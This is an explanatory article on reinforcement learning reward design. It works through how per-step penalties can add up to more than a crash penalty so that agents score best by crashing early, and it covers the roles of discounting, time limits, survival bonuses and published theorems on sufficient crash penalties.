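# When accumulated per-step penalties outweigh a one-time crash penalty in reinforcement learning

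## How the rewards of an episode are added into one score

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Its designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to every step and often includes a small penalty for each step and a single large penalty for crashing. If the task lasts long enough, the small penalties add up to more than the large one, and the program gets the best score by crashing early.

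Suppose a simulated car loses 1 point for every second on the road and 100 points for a collision, which also ends the run. A safe five-minute trip scores −300, while driving into a wall after ten seconds scores −110, from 10 points lost for time and 100 for the collision. The designer wanted the safe trip, but the crash scores 190 points higher, so an effective learning program will eventually find it.

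### Rewards and returns

The agent is the program that learns and makes decisions, and its environment is everything it interacts with. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, describes their interaction as a loop. At each time step the agent receives the state (for a car, its position, its speed and the traffic around it) and selects an action. One step later it receives a reward and a new state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one complete run, such as a trip or an attempt to walk, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in it.

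The return is the sum of all rewards along a trajectory. For an episode of $T$ steps with rewards $r_1$ to $r_T$ it is

$$G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T.$$

Many systems use a discounted sum instead, in which a reward counts for less the further it lies in the future:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. For example, a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. The total of a steady penalty is limited in the same way, and this limit affects the break-even length, which is the number of remaining steps at which finishing the trip and crashing now give equal return.

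In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox distinguishes two discount factors that are easy to confuse. One is part of the problem and determines how the return is computed. The other is a setting of the learning algorithm, usually 0.99 or lower, which makes training more stable but shifts the algorithm's target away from the task's objective. The difference is large in driving, where a time step often lasts a tenth of a second. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 23 seconds ahead keeps a tenth of its value, and an event a minute ahead has almost no effect. Knox recommends no discounting in the problem itself for episodic tasks.

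Discounting also changes the best time to incur a penalty. The legged robot in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) received its positive reward at the end of the episode and penalties throughout, with larger ones while it walked. With a discount factor below 1, it scored better by delaying those penalties as long as possible, and the designers added another penalty for stalling.

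### How a reward function ranks trajectories

Most environments involve chance, so one policy can produce many trajectories. A policy's score is its expected return, the average of the trajectories' returns weighted by their probabilities, and an optimal policy is one whose expected return no other policy exceeds. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out that the returns also define a preference ordering over trajectories. This ordering exists before training starts and does not depend on the choice of algorithm ("Learning is not a consideration", in the words of Knox's slides) or on whether the designer of the reward function ever worked it out. In the opening example, the choice of 1 and 100 fixed the ranking of the two drives.

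Expected return is an average over outcomes, so a reward function ranks risky policies as well as single outcomes. Knox gives a successful drive a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50, which is the order most people would want. A policy that succeeds nine times in ten and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above leaving the car parked. The two options are equal at a success probability of five in six, the indifference point of this reward function. A designer could therefore order the three outcomes correctly and still approve a car that crashes on one trip in ten.

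### Termination and truncation

No reward counts after an episode terminates. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* models termination as entry into an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and always yields zero reward, so the value of a terminal state is zero. When a crash ends the episode, the agent therefore loses every reward it would still have earned and avoids every penalty it would still have incurred.

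Whether an agent scores higher by continuing an episode or ending it depends on the sign of the rewards that remain. *DERAIL* (2020), a suite of small test tasks for learning algorithms, isolates this effect in an environment with three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third and end the episode. The task has two versions that differ only in their rewards. The best policy stays until time runs out if every reward is +1, and leaves at once if every reward is −1.

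Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes how episodes rank, but adding a constant to every reward can. Knox points out that adding a constant is harmless only if all possible trajectories from a given state have the same length, and termination makes lengths differ. If the car in the opening example receives 1 extra point per second, the score for the five-minute trip rises from −300 to 0, while the score for the ten-second crash rises only from −110 to −100, so the trip now ranks above the crash. *Rewards*, a page in the documentation of the widely used driving simulator highway-env, is inconsistent on this point. It justifies rescaling rewards to between 0 and 1 because shifting them leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but then forbids negative rewards because they may encourage the agent to end an episode early by colliding. The second statement is correct when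 episodes vary in length.

Truncation is different. Here the software stops an episode for practical reasons, typically a time limit, while the learning algorithm still estimates the reward that would have followed. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, set out how the two cases enter the arithmetic of training. Many algorithms do not wait for the full return. After each step they form a target $y$ from the reward just received and their current estimate $\hat v$ of the value of the next state $s'$:

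$$y = r \ \text{ at termination}, \qquad y = r + \gamma\,\hat v(s') \ \text{ otherwise, time-outs included.}$$

If a program treats a time-out as a termination, it wrongly drops the second term. With negative rewards, the agent then learns that reaching the time limit also ends the penalties, so it underestimates the total penalty for a long trip.

This mistake was common for years, partly because Gym, a standard library of training environments, used to report both kinds of ending with a single flag, "done". Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains why version 0.26 split the flag in two, and reports that in July 2022 only one of the top four search results for a tutorial on a popular algorithm handled the difference correctly. Ordinary benchmarks include both kinds of ending. According to *Learning to Locomote* (2020), simulated walkers such as Hopper and Humanoid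 have a default limit of 1,000 steps and also a terminal condition of their own. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes keeping the two apart as standard practice.

A time limit can also be part of the task, as in a contest to get furthest in a fixed time. Reaching the limit then counts as termination, and the agent needs to know how much time remains. Pardo and colleagues gave a simulated one-legged hopper the remaining time, and it learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance. The fall did not lower its score, because nothing after the limit counted.

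### Why designers charge for every step

Per-step penalties encourage an agent to finish quickly. Suppose a robot in a maze receives 1 point for escaping and nothing otherwise, without discounting. Every escape then scores 1, whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand, so the robot has no reason to hurry. If it instead receives −1 per step, the return is the escape time with a minus sign, and faster escapes score higher. This works as long as the exit is the only way to end the episode, but a second way out can cause problems. Course notes from the University of Illinois describe a grid world with good exits and a bad one worth −1. When the reward on ordinary squares is strongly negative, the agent heads straight for the good exits even at the risk of landing in the bad one.

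Other penalties save energy or smooth the motion. For a robot arm that picks up and places objects, *Finite Markov Decision Processes* suggests a small negative reward at each step, based on how jerky the movement is. The legged robot mentioned above was penalized for joint torque, joint acceleration and abrupt changes of action. Knox and colleagues' longer list for driving includes travel time, fuel, wear on the vehicle and passengers' experience. They do not regard such terms as mistakes. A reward function that leaves out passenger comfort scores comfortable and uncomfortable rides the same, and a correctly weighted fuel penalty should have almost no effect on how often the car crashes, because avoiding a collision is worth so much more than the fuel.

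A reward function is usually a weighted sum, and the weights are its weak point because designers tend to choose each one by asking whether that term looks right on its own. *Reward Redesign*, the web page of a small traffic-simulation project, gives an example in which each term is reasonable. The car is penalized for deviating from a target speed, for bad spacing and for control effort, and *Reward Redesign* reports that these penalties come to about −0.5 per step. Over an episode of 5,000 steps they add up to about −2,500, while the collision penalty was only −1.

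The way designers choose rewards helps explain such gaps. Knox and colleagues corresponded with the researchers behind eight papers on autonomous driving about how they had designed their rewards. All eight had started with a weighted sum and adjusted its weights or terms by trial and error until the trained agent behaved acceptably. A survey of 24 expert practitioners that Knox reports found the same habit in 92% of them. The slides also describe a study in which experts wrote rewards for an agent that has to keep itself fed and watered in a small grid. In that study, 83% of the experts used the reward to rank states by desirability, from −1 for the worst to 1 for the best. This method rates each state separately, although the agent optimises the sum of rewards over time. When food and water were far apart, 53% of the experts' submitted reward functions failed to encode the task.

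Even careful reasoning about the size of a crash penalty can consider only a single step. *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets −500 for a crash and −100 for a minor collision so that safety "clearly dominates" the small per-step terms. Whether it does depends on how many steps those terms accumulate over. In this case they can never sum to less than zero, so the agent has no accumulating penalties to escape by crashing. However, it could accumulate enough reward for movement to outweigh the crash penalty.

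*Simulating, Fast and Slow* (2024) chooses its failure penalty based on episode totals. Its agent loses 1 point for each call to a computationally intensive simulator, up to a budget of $L$ calls, so the worst successful episode scores $-L$. The penalty for failing after $l$ calls is $-(L-l)-1$. Adding the $-l$ from those calls gives every failed episode a total of $-L-1$, one point below the worst success. The penalty is larger when the agent has made fewer calls, so failing early doesn't improve its score.

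### A wrong ranking or unfinished learning

An agent may keep crashing in training because its reward function ranks crashing first, or because it has not yet learned to succeed. Its behavior looks the same in both cases. More training fixes unfinished learning, but it only makes the agent crash more reliably if the reward function ranks crashing first.

They are harder to separate than this suggests, because a half-trained agent can score higher by crashing early even under a sound reward function. If the car from the opening example gets 500 points for arriving, the safe trip scores +200 and an early crash still scores −110, so the safe trip correctly ranks higher. But an agent that cannot yet steer may wander for four minutes before it hits something, and score −340. Crashing after ten seconds scores much better, so an agent learning by trial and error may well learn to do that first and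 then keep doing it.

Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019) plotted such a trap in *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*. They balanced a simulated pendulum using a controller with one adjustable number, so they could plot the cost for every setting. The best setting was near −0.1. When they ended episodes as soon as the pendulum leaned too far, a second low point appeared at 0.5, where the controller pushes the pendulum past the limit and so stops the costs from accumulating. They call this a false optimum because balancing still scores better, but a search that starts nearby will settle there. In their view, earlier literature had not sufficiently emphasised the danger of combining termination with negative rewards.

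Published results often don't show how much of an agent's crashing comes from its reward function and how much from imperfect optimisation. Knox and colleagues found that most of the driving papers they examined closely for added behavioural hints in the reward judged trained agents by measures other than return, which makes the two causes hard to separate. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a robot arm that loses 0.05 reward per step, to discourage long detours. In preliminary runs, a collision ended the episode, and a version of the agent without the paper's added safety term collapsed to a 100% collision rate. The paper attributes this to a failure to learn, and its designers let the arm pass through obstacles with a penalty for each step instead. That explanation may be right, since the arm also earned reward for approaching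 its goal. But combining a step penalty with ending the episode on contact can also give an early collision the highest return. The collision rate alone cannot show which explanation is correct, but comparing the return of one of those collisions with the return of a successful reach would.

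## When an early crash scores higher than a long safe trip

Crashing now scores higher than finishing when the penalties still to come exceed the crash penalty and the goal reward combined. Let $c$ be the per-step penalty, $P$ the crash penalty, $g$ the reward for reaching the goal and $n$ the number of steps left. Without discounting, finishing returns $g - cn$ and crashing at once returns $-P$, so the crash wins when

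$$-P > g - c\,n, \quad \text{which means} \quad c\,n > P + g.$$

The two returns are equal at the break-even length:

$$n^* = \frac{P + g}{c}.$$

The goal reward stands beside the crash penalty because a crash forfeits it.

### A delivery robot

A delivery robot takes 10 steps a second and loses 0.1 points on each. It loses 100 points for a crash and gains 50 for a delivery. A delivery and an immediate crash return the same total when the delivery takes 150/0.1 = 1,500 steps, or 150 seconds. A 120-second delivery returns 50 − 120 = −70, which is better than the −100 for an immediate crash, but a 300-second delivery returns 50 − 300 = −250, which is worse. A designer who tests only short deliveries won't notice that the reward function favors crashing over long ones.

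If the nearest wall is 20 seconds (200 steps) away, the robot loses 20 points before it crashes, for a total return of −120. The break-even length therefore rises by 200 steps, to 1,700.

Only the penalties for the remaining steps affect whether crashing scores higher than finishing, because the robot keeps the penalties it has already received whatever it does next. Suppose that, 20 seconds into the two-minute delivery, the robot finds a closed street that adds a minute. With 160 seconds left, crashing now scores higher than finishing, although finishing scored higher at the start.

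Learning algorithms make this comparison when they estimate value. *ReBound* (2026), a paper on fast autonomous driving, explains that the learned value counts rewards and penalties only up to the first collision. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) warns that in tasks that can end in several ways, excessive penalties may push the agent to end the episode sooner without finishing the task.

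The formula also shows when a step penalty is harmless. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses a delivery task on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50, and either one ends the episode. Each step loses 1 point on white road and 2 on brick, plus 1 more at a roadblock. Even if every step lost 3 points, an immediate crash would outscore a successful trip only if the trip took more than about 33 steps, which is long for such a small grid. According to the paper, reaching the destination gives the highest return from every cell of its map.

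### How discounting hides the problem

With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, finishing in $n$ steps returns

$$-c\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^{\,n-1} g.$$

However long the trip, the accumulated penalty stays below $c/(1-\gamma)$. A crash penalty above that bound therefore makes finishing the better choice at every length. If $P$ is below the bound, a break-even length still exists. Discounting makes it longer for the delivery robot, but can make it shorter when the goal reward is much larger than the crash penalty, because a distant goal reward shrinks too. For the 3,000-step delivery, where an immediate crash always returns −100, the numbers are:

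| Discount factor | Bound on accumulated penalty | Return of finishing | Higher return | Break-even length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | −10 | finishing | none |
| 0.999 | 100 | −92.5 | finishing | none |
| 0.9995 | 200 | −144 | crash | about 1,830 steps |
| 1 (no discounting) | none | −250 | crash | 1,500 steps |

At a discount factor of 0.999, the delivery scores only 7.5 points higher than the crash. Above about 0.9991, the crash scores higher, with no change to any reward.

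The bound also determines when a robot that is going to crash should do so. Postponing the crash by one step adds a step penalty of $c$ but reduces the discounted crash penalty by $(1-\gamma)P$. With $\gamma = 0.9995$, waiting one step adds 0.1 points of penalty and removes only 0.05, so the robot should crash immediately. With $\gamma = 0.99$, waiting removes 1 point for the same 0.1 added, so the robot scores better by postponing the crash indefinitely.

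A low discount factor hides the wrong ranking but doesn't produce a good delivery robot. At 0.99, the 50 points for a delivery 3,000 steps away are worth less than a billionth of a point now, so delivering scores practically the same as wandering about. An engineer who wants the robot to plan further ahead has good reason to raise the discount factor, but the robot may then start to crash.

Some schedules raise the discount factor during training. Hämäläinen and colleagues cite OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, as an example. In their pendulum experiments, longer episodes made the false optima more pronounced because the pendulum had more time to drift away and accumulate penalties. They therefore suggest starting with a short horizon and lengthening it gradually. This makes sense if the final discount factor ranks the outcomes correctly. For the delivery robot, a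 schedule that rises from 0.999 to 0.9995 would first teach it to deliver, then make crashing score higher than delivering.

### Time steps, time limits and small terms

Suppose an engineer doubles the robot's control rate to 20 steps a second and leaves the per-step penalty at 0.1. The same 300-second trip now takes 6,000 steps, and its total penalty doubles from 300 to 600 points. The break-even length is still 1,500 steps, but the robot now takes those steps in only 75 seconds.

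*Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) gives the scaling that avoids this. If $r$ is the reward per unit of time and $\delta t$ is the length of a step, the reward for each step should be $r\,\delta t$ and the discount factor $\gamma^{\delta t}$. At 20 steps a second, the robot's penalty becomes 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.999 becomes about 0.9995. The return for finishing is then −92.5, as before.

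Correcting only the discount factor is worse than correcting neither it nor the per-step penalty. With neither corrected, finishing the trip returns −99.6, slightly more than crashing. With only the discount factor corrected, finishing returns about −187.5, far less than crashing. The crash penalty and the goal reward must stay the same because each applies once, not at every step. Halving every number in the reward function would leave break-even at 75 seconds.

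*An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies a smaller mismatch in how discrete sums approximate continuous-time returns. The usual return leaves the first reward undiscounted, although that reward arrives at the end of a time step. If all steps have the same length, this multiplies every return by the same factor and changes no ranking, but it can change rankings if step lengths vary.

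Simulators often use more than one time step. In the humanoid simulation that Hämäläinen and colleagues used, the physics updated 75 times a second, but the agent chose actions 15 times a second. A fixed penalty would accumulate five times as fast if the code applied it at every physics update instead of every action, so a reader cannot calculate a break-even time from the reward weights alone. Of ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely in their driving study, only one thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step.

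A time limit caps the accumulated penalty if the software treats reaching it as termination, but not if it treats it as truncation. If every episode terminates after 900 steps, a robot that waits loses 90 points, which is better than crashing. But this robot can never make a 300-second delivery, so the limit has only removed the long trips from the task.

A time limit can also end an episode before a crash is counted, as with the hopper that threw itself forward just before the end. The legged robot in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* earns its main reward during the last second of a six-second episode. If this reward period is too short, the robot learns to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment, which would make a real robot crash.

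Several small per-step penalties can together outweigh the crash penalty even if none of them does alone. Suppose the delivery robot's penalty of 0.1 points per step consists of 0.04 for time, 0.03 for energy and 0.03 for jerky movement. The break-even length is 3,750 steps for the time penalty alone and 5,000 for each of the others, so a 3,000-step delivery is shorter than all three. With the penalties combined, the break-even length drops to 1,500 steps, which the delivery exceeds.

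Per-step penalties make crashing attractive when the robot can't avoid them by standing still. A parked robot uses no energy and makes no jerky movements, so penalties on those encourage it to park. Hämäläinen and colleagues found the same effect in their pendulum task when nothing ended the episode early. One false optimum was to let the pendulum hang down without effort, which they compare to a simulated humanoid resting on the ground because its effort penalty is too high. A time penalty, however, continues while the robot is parked. If the delivery robot waits out a limit of 3,000 steps, it loses 120 points, which is a better score than delivering but a worse one than crashing.

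### Adding a constant to every step

Designers can offset a per-step penalty with a survival bonus, a constant positive reward for every step on which the episode has not ended in failure. The effect of such a constant follows from a short proof. Let two trajectories have $T_1$ and $T_2$ steps and returns $G_1$ and $G_2$. Adding $b$ to every reward raises each return by $b$ times its number of steps, so the difference between the returns becomes

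$$(G_1 - G_2) + b\,(T_1 - T_2).$$

If the lengths are equal, the second term is zero and no value of $b$ changes the order. If the first trajectory is longer, it ranks higher whenever

$$b > \frac{G_2 - G_1}{T_1 - T_2},$$

and lower whenever $b$ is below that value. Some constant will therefore reverse the order of any two trajectories of different lengths. Discounting changes the threshold, but the added amount still depends on length.

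For the delivery robot, the threshold is 150/3,000 = 0.05 points per step. With a bonus of 0.06, the long delivery returns −70 and scores higher than the crash. In this example, the bonus has the same effect as reducing the time penalty from 0.1 to 0.04 points per step.

A bonus above 0.1 creates the opposite fault. With a bonus of 0.12, the robot gains 0.02 points on every step, so a direct delivery returns 110, while one that wanders for another five minutes before arriving returns 170. Without discounting or a time limit, the robot can always gain more by arriving later. Discounting again hides the fault up to a point, because delaying then gives a higher return only when the net gain per step, divided by $1-\gamma$, roughly exceeds the goal reward. With $\gamma = 0.9995$ the quotient is 40 and the robot should still deliver, but with $\gamma = 0.9999$ it is 200 and the robot should never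 arrive.

Any bonus between 0.05 and 0.1 makes deliveries of up to 3,000 steps score higher than a crash and still gives the robot a reason to hurry. The range narrows as trips get longer, because the lower limit is $c - (P+g)/n$. The grid task of Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues discourages dawdling in a similar way. The robot can repeatedly collect coins worth 1 point, but a coin can at most cancel the penalty for moving along the road, so circling never raises its score.

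Hämäläinen and colleagues recommend converting costs into rewards between 0 and 1 and keeping early termination, so that the designer doesn't have to tune a bonus or a termination penalty. This suits balancing tasks, where the aim is to last longer, although it slowed optimization in their pendulum tests. In a delivery task, it would reward the agent for arriving late.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove an extreme version of the offset effect in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They study an idealised agent that knows its environment exactly, and define death as the point after which it receives no more observations and takes no more actions. They show that death is equivalent to entering a state that yields zero reward forever. If all rewards are non-negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death (they exclude situations where every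 action has zero value). If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Here the crash penalty and the goal reward in the break-even formula are both zero, so the break-even length is also zero. If the agent may also crash by accident, $P$ must outweigh the uncertainty as well, and the theorems in the next section give bounds for that case.

The same problem can arise when nobody chooses a per-step penalty. In adversarial imitation learning, a program called a discriminator compares the agent's behavior with an expert's demonstrations and supplies the reward. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, point out that one common formula makes every reward positive and another makes every reward negative, while the software implicitly assigns zero after the episode ends. In their example, the expert goes from a first state to a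 second and then to the goal. With the positive formula and a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that returns once to the first state before finishing scores lower than the expert only if the first move gets less than about a fiftieth of the last move's reward. A fully trained discriminator gives the first move about three-fifths of the last move's reward, so the detour scores higher.

A formula that allows both signs doesn't fully solve this. Kostrikov and colleagues note that early in training the discriminator easily recognises an untrained agent, so most rewards are negative and agents commonly learn to end episodes early. Their remedy is to also learn a reward for the state after an episode ends, which works like a learned bonus or penalty for ending. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) instead proposes rewards that can take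 either sign. In the ideal case, expert actions receive a fixed reward and all others receive a penalty of the same size, so the agent gains nothing by looping or ending the episode early, but a real system with an untrained agent is still some way from this ideal.

*DERAIL* warns that a bias towards ending episodes early gives an algorithm misleadingly high scores on tasks where ending early happens to be right. An algorithm with this bias does well on one version of the paper's three-state task and poorly on the other.

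When rewards are learned from human comparisons, a constant added to every step's reward is left undetermined. People typically compare two clips of equal length, so the constant cancels out. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a maze with −1 per step. If learning shifts this to +1, the best policy avoids the exit, yet the predicted human choices stay the same. In their episodic grid worlds, this kind of learning performed "catastrophically poorly" without a workaround. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes one solution, continuing each finished episode with endless steps that earn exactly zero. The zeros fix a reference point, so the sign of every other reward has a definite meaning.

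### When progress rewards make a crash affordable

Accumulated progress rewards can also outweigh a crash penalty, but this causes a different fault. Suppose the delivery robot gains 0.1 points per step for progress and there is no time penalty, with the crash penalty and goal reward unchanged. A 3,000-step delivery returns 350, a crash halfway returns 150 − 100 = 50, and staying parked returns 0. Crashing therefore scores higher than staying parked but lower than delivering, and continuing always scores higher than crashing because every remaining step adds reward.

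This reward gives the robot no incentive to crash, but too little incentive to avoid the risk of crashing. If the robot completed one delivery in ten and crashed halfway on the others, its average return would be 80, so driving would still score higher than staying parked. When accumulated penalties outweigh the crash penalty, a crash scores higher than even a successful trip, and the earliest possible crash scores highest. Knox and colleagues' driving study found that seven of nine reward functions ranked crashing halfway through a trip above staying parked. This is evidence about risk tolerance, but it does not show that those functions ranked a crash above a successful trip.

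Discounting limits accumulated penalties, which makes an early crash less attractive. When the robot earns progress rewards, however, discounting makes a risky trip more attractive, because it shrinks a distant crash penalty more than the rewards earned on the way there. Without discounting, the robot must earn progress rewards for 1,000 steps to offset the crash penalty. With a discount factor of 0.999, about 693 steps are enough, judged from the start of the trip. On a long enough trip, the rewards outweigh any fixed crash penalty, because a crash far enough in the future counts for almost nothing. Raising the discount factor makes a risky trip less attractive, but it can also lead the robot to prefer crashing early.

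Many reward functions contain both progress rewards and per-step penalties, and the sign of their sum can change during a trip. *SceneFactory* (2026), a driving simulator, rewards progress along the route and penalizes idling, leaving the road and coming too close to other vehicles or the road edge. It deducts 10 points for a rollover or similar crash and gives a collision a penalty weight of 6. On an open road, the progress reward can outweigh the per-step penalties, so the vehicle can learn to take too much risk. In a traffic jam, progress stops and each idle step is penalized with a weight of 0.05. If the other terms are zero, 120 idle steps add up to the same penalty as a collision, not counting the goal reward that a collision would forfeit. The reward function can therefore favor crashing over waiting in a long queue.

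## Theorems on how large the crash penalty must be

A trip that may fail needs a larger crash penalty than a trip that is certain to succeed. The break-even formula compares an immediate crash with a certain arrival. Suppose instead that the long trip ends in a crash with probability $q$ and at the goal otherwise. To keep the algebra short, suppose also that both outcomes take all $n$ steps. The expected return of the trip is then

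$$-c\,n + (1-q)\,g - q\,P,$$

and an immediate crash still returns $-P$. The crash wins when $-P$ is the larger of the two. Collecting the terms in $P$ gives

$$P < \frac{c\,n}{1-q} - g.$$

The division by $1-q$ appears because a larger crash penalty also hurts the long trip. Each extra point lowers the return of an immediate crash by 1 and the return of the trip by $q$, so the gap between them widens by only $1-q$. For the delivery robot, which loses 0.1 points per step and gains 50 for a delivery, the crash penalty must exceed these values:

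| Chance that the trip ends in a crash | Two-minute delivery | Five-minute delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 250 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 325 |
| 0.5 | 190 | 550 |
| 0.9 | 1,150 | 2,950 |
| 0.99 | 11,950 | 29,950 |

The robot's actual crash penalty of 100 is enough for a two-minute delivery only if fewer than one trip in five fails. The assumption about length makes the figures somewhat too high, since a failed trip usually ends early and incurs fewer step penalties. If failed trips crash halfway on average, the required crash penalty for the two-minute delivery at $q = 0.2$ drops from 100 to 85.

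The probability $q$ depends on both the route and the robot's skill. A robot that has barely begun to learn crashes on nearly every trip, and if $q$ is 1, no crash penalty makes setting out better than crashing at once. The theorems below avoid this difficulty because they apply only to optimal policies.

### When the crash comes some steps after the mistake

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) calls a state irrecoverable if no crash has happened yet but no action can prevent one, as when a car is going too fast to stop in time. The paper proves how large the crash penalty must be for an optimal policy never to enter such a state.

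Their lemma assumes that each action in a given state always has the same result. It also assumes that task rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, that the discount factor is below 1, and that from any irrecoverable state, every sequence of actions leads to a crash within $H^*$ steps. For the car, $H^*$ is at most the number of steps it needs to brake to a standstill.

After a crash the agent stays in the crashed state and receives $-C$ at every step for ever. Lemma 3.1 states that if

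$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max},$$

then every safe action has a higher optimal value than every unsafe one. The proof compares the best case after a mistake with the worst case without one:

1. After an unsafe action, the agent can at best collect $r_{\max}$ for $H^*$ steps and then $-C$ for ever. This is worth at most $\big(r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H^*}) - C\gamma^{H^*}\big)/(1-\gamma)$.
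2. After a safe action, the agent can avoid crashing for ever. Even if it gets the lowest reward at every step, this is worth at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$.
3. Requiring the first value to be smaller than the second and solving for $C$ gives the condition.

$C$ looks much smaller than an ordinary crash penalty because it recurs at every step. The equivalent one-time penalty is $C/(1-\gamma)$, which is also the penalty that Thomas and colleagues' algorithm assigns to a crashed state. With rewards between −1 and 0, a discount factor of 0.99 and $H^* = 10$, the lemma requires $C$ to exceed about 1.106, which is equivalent to a one-time penalty of about 111. The simple bound $c/(1-\gamma)$ from the last section gives 100. The lemma's bound is higher because the agent chooses the fatal action up to ten steps before the crash, and discounting shrinks the penalty over those steps.

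The proof is one step short because it counts $H^*$ steps from the unsafe action, whereas the assumption counts them from the irrecoverable state that action leads to. The crash can therefore come at step $H^*+1$, so the exponent should also be $H^*+1$. Here, this correction raises the one-time penalty only slightly, from 110.6 to 111.7.

The length of the delay matters far more. With the corrected exponent, a delay of 100 steps requires a crash penalty of about 276, and a delay of 500 steps requires about 15,400. For a heavy vehicle with a fast control loop, the delay may last many steps even if the vehicle can stop within seconds.

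The lemma gives a sufficient penalty, which can be well above the smallest one that works. For example, suppose the delivery robot has a discount factor of 0.9995 and needs ten steps to stop. Its largest reward is 49.9 points, for the step that completes a delivery. The proof allows for that reward at every step between the mistake and the crash, so the lemma requires a one-time penalty of about 750. For a five-minute delivery, any penalty above 144 would be enough.

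### Whether the penalty distorts the task

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that if an agent can avoid failure altogether, a large enough crash penalty makes the optimal policy do so without changing which safe route scores best. The viability kernel is the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure for ever. From all other states, failure is inevitable. If the time to failure outside the kernel has an upper limit $T_f$, there is a finite threshold $p^*$. For every crash penalty above $p^*$, the optimal policies never fail from inside the kernel, and they score as well there as any policy that never fails. Raising the penalty further changes nothing inside the kernel, because an optimal agent that starts there never incurs it.

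The proof rests on making the inevitable-failure states unattractive. The value of those states falls without limit as the penalty grows, while the value of staying inside the kernel has a floor that doesn't depend on the penalty. At some finite penalty, leaving the kernel is therefore worse than staying, whatever the state. For the example above, with rewards between −1 and 0, a discount factor of 0.99 and $T_f = 10$, Massiani and colleagues' formula gives

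$$p^* = \left(\frac{1}{0.99} + 100\right)\cdot\frac{1}{0.99^{10}} \approx 111.7,$$

which matches the corrected version of Lemma 3.1.

They also work out a case where the exact threshold has a simple form. A robot stands on a shelf and loses 1 point per second until it reaches the far end, where the reward is 0. If it drives off the near edge, it gains 1 point per second while falling and then breaks. In the settings they plot, crossing the shelf takes 5 seconds and the fall takes 1. Without discounting, crossing from the near edge returns −5 and falling returns 1 minus the crash penalty, so crossing is better only if the penalty exceeds 6.

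In this example, discounting has two opposite effects. Massiani and colleagues measure it by a time constant $\tau$, the time in which the weight of a future reward falls to about 37%. Their formula gives a threshold of about 5.9 for $\tau = 100$ seconds, 4.2 for $\tau = 1.45$ seconds and 59 for $\tau = 0.2$ seconds. A moderately short time constant lowers the threshold because it shrinks the accumulated penalty for crossing. A very short one raises it steeply because the crash comes at the end of the fall and is heavily discounted. The last section's finding that a lower discount factor makes crashing less attractive holds when the crash is immediate, but can fail when the crash comes some time after the mistake.

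In one example, a satellite fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, and it loses up to 2 points per step for high speed and thruster use. With a discount factor of 0.6, these per-step penalties total at most 5. Yet some states from which the satellite could still be saved scored lower than states from which it couldn't, until the failure penalty reached 136. Each step between the mistake and the failure multiplies the failure penalty by 0.6, so after seven steps less than 3% of it remains.

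Massiani and colleagues therefore advise that if one inevitable-failure state leads to another, the designer should penalize the earlier one, because discounting then reduces the penalty less. Positive task rewards inside the viability kernel never raise the threshold, but negative ones, such as per-step penalties for time or energy, can. If every task reward is zero, any positive crash penalty is enough.

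The theorem fails if the designer accepts a small risk of failure. In an example from Massiani and colleagues, one action is safe and earns nothing, while the other earns 1 point and leads to failure. The designer's risk limit allows the second action 10% of the time, but no crash penalty reliably produces that behavior. The agent always chooses failure if the penalty is below 10 and never does if it is above 10. At exactly 10, the two actions have equal value, so choosing failure every time is as good as choosing it 10% of the time.

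### When no route is completely safe

On most real routes even the best driver has some chance of crashing, so the viability kernel may be empty. Massiani and colleagues expect that penalizing failure would then hurt the agent's task performance, and suggest limiting the risk instead. A theorem for this case has to compare probabilities of crashing, because no policy can rule out a crash.

Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, study planning problems in which the agent may enter a state from which it can't reach the goal. They show that if the finite penalty for such dead ends is large enough, the optimal policy is the one most likely to reach the goal. If several policies are equally likely to reach it, the optimal one has the lowest expected cost.

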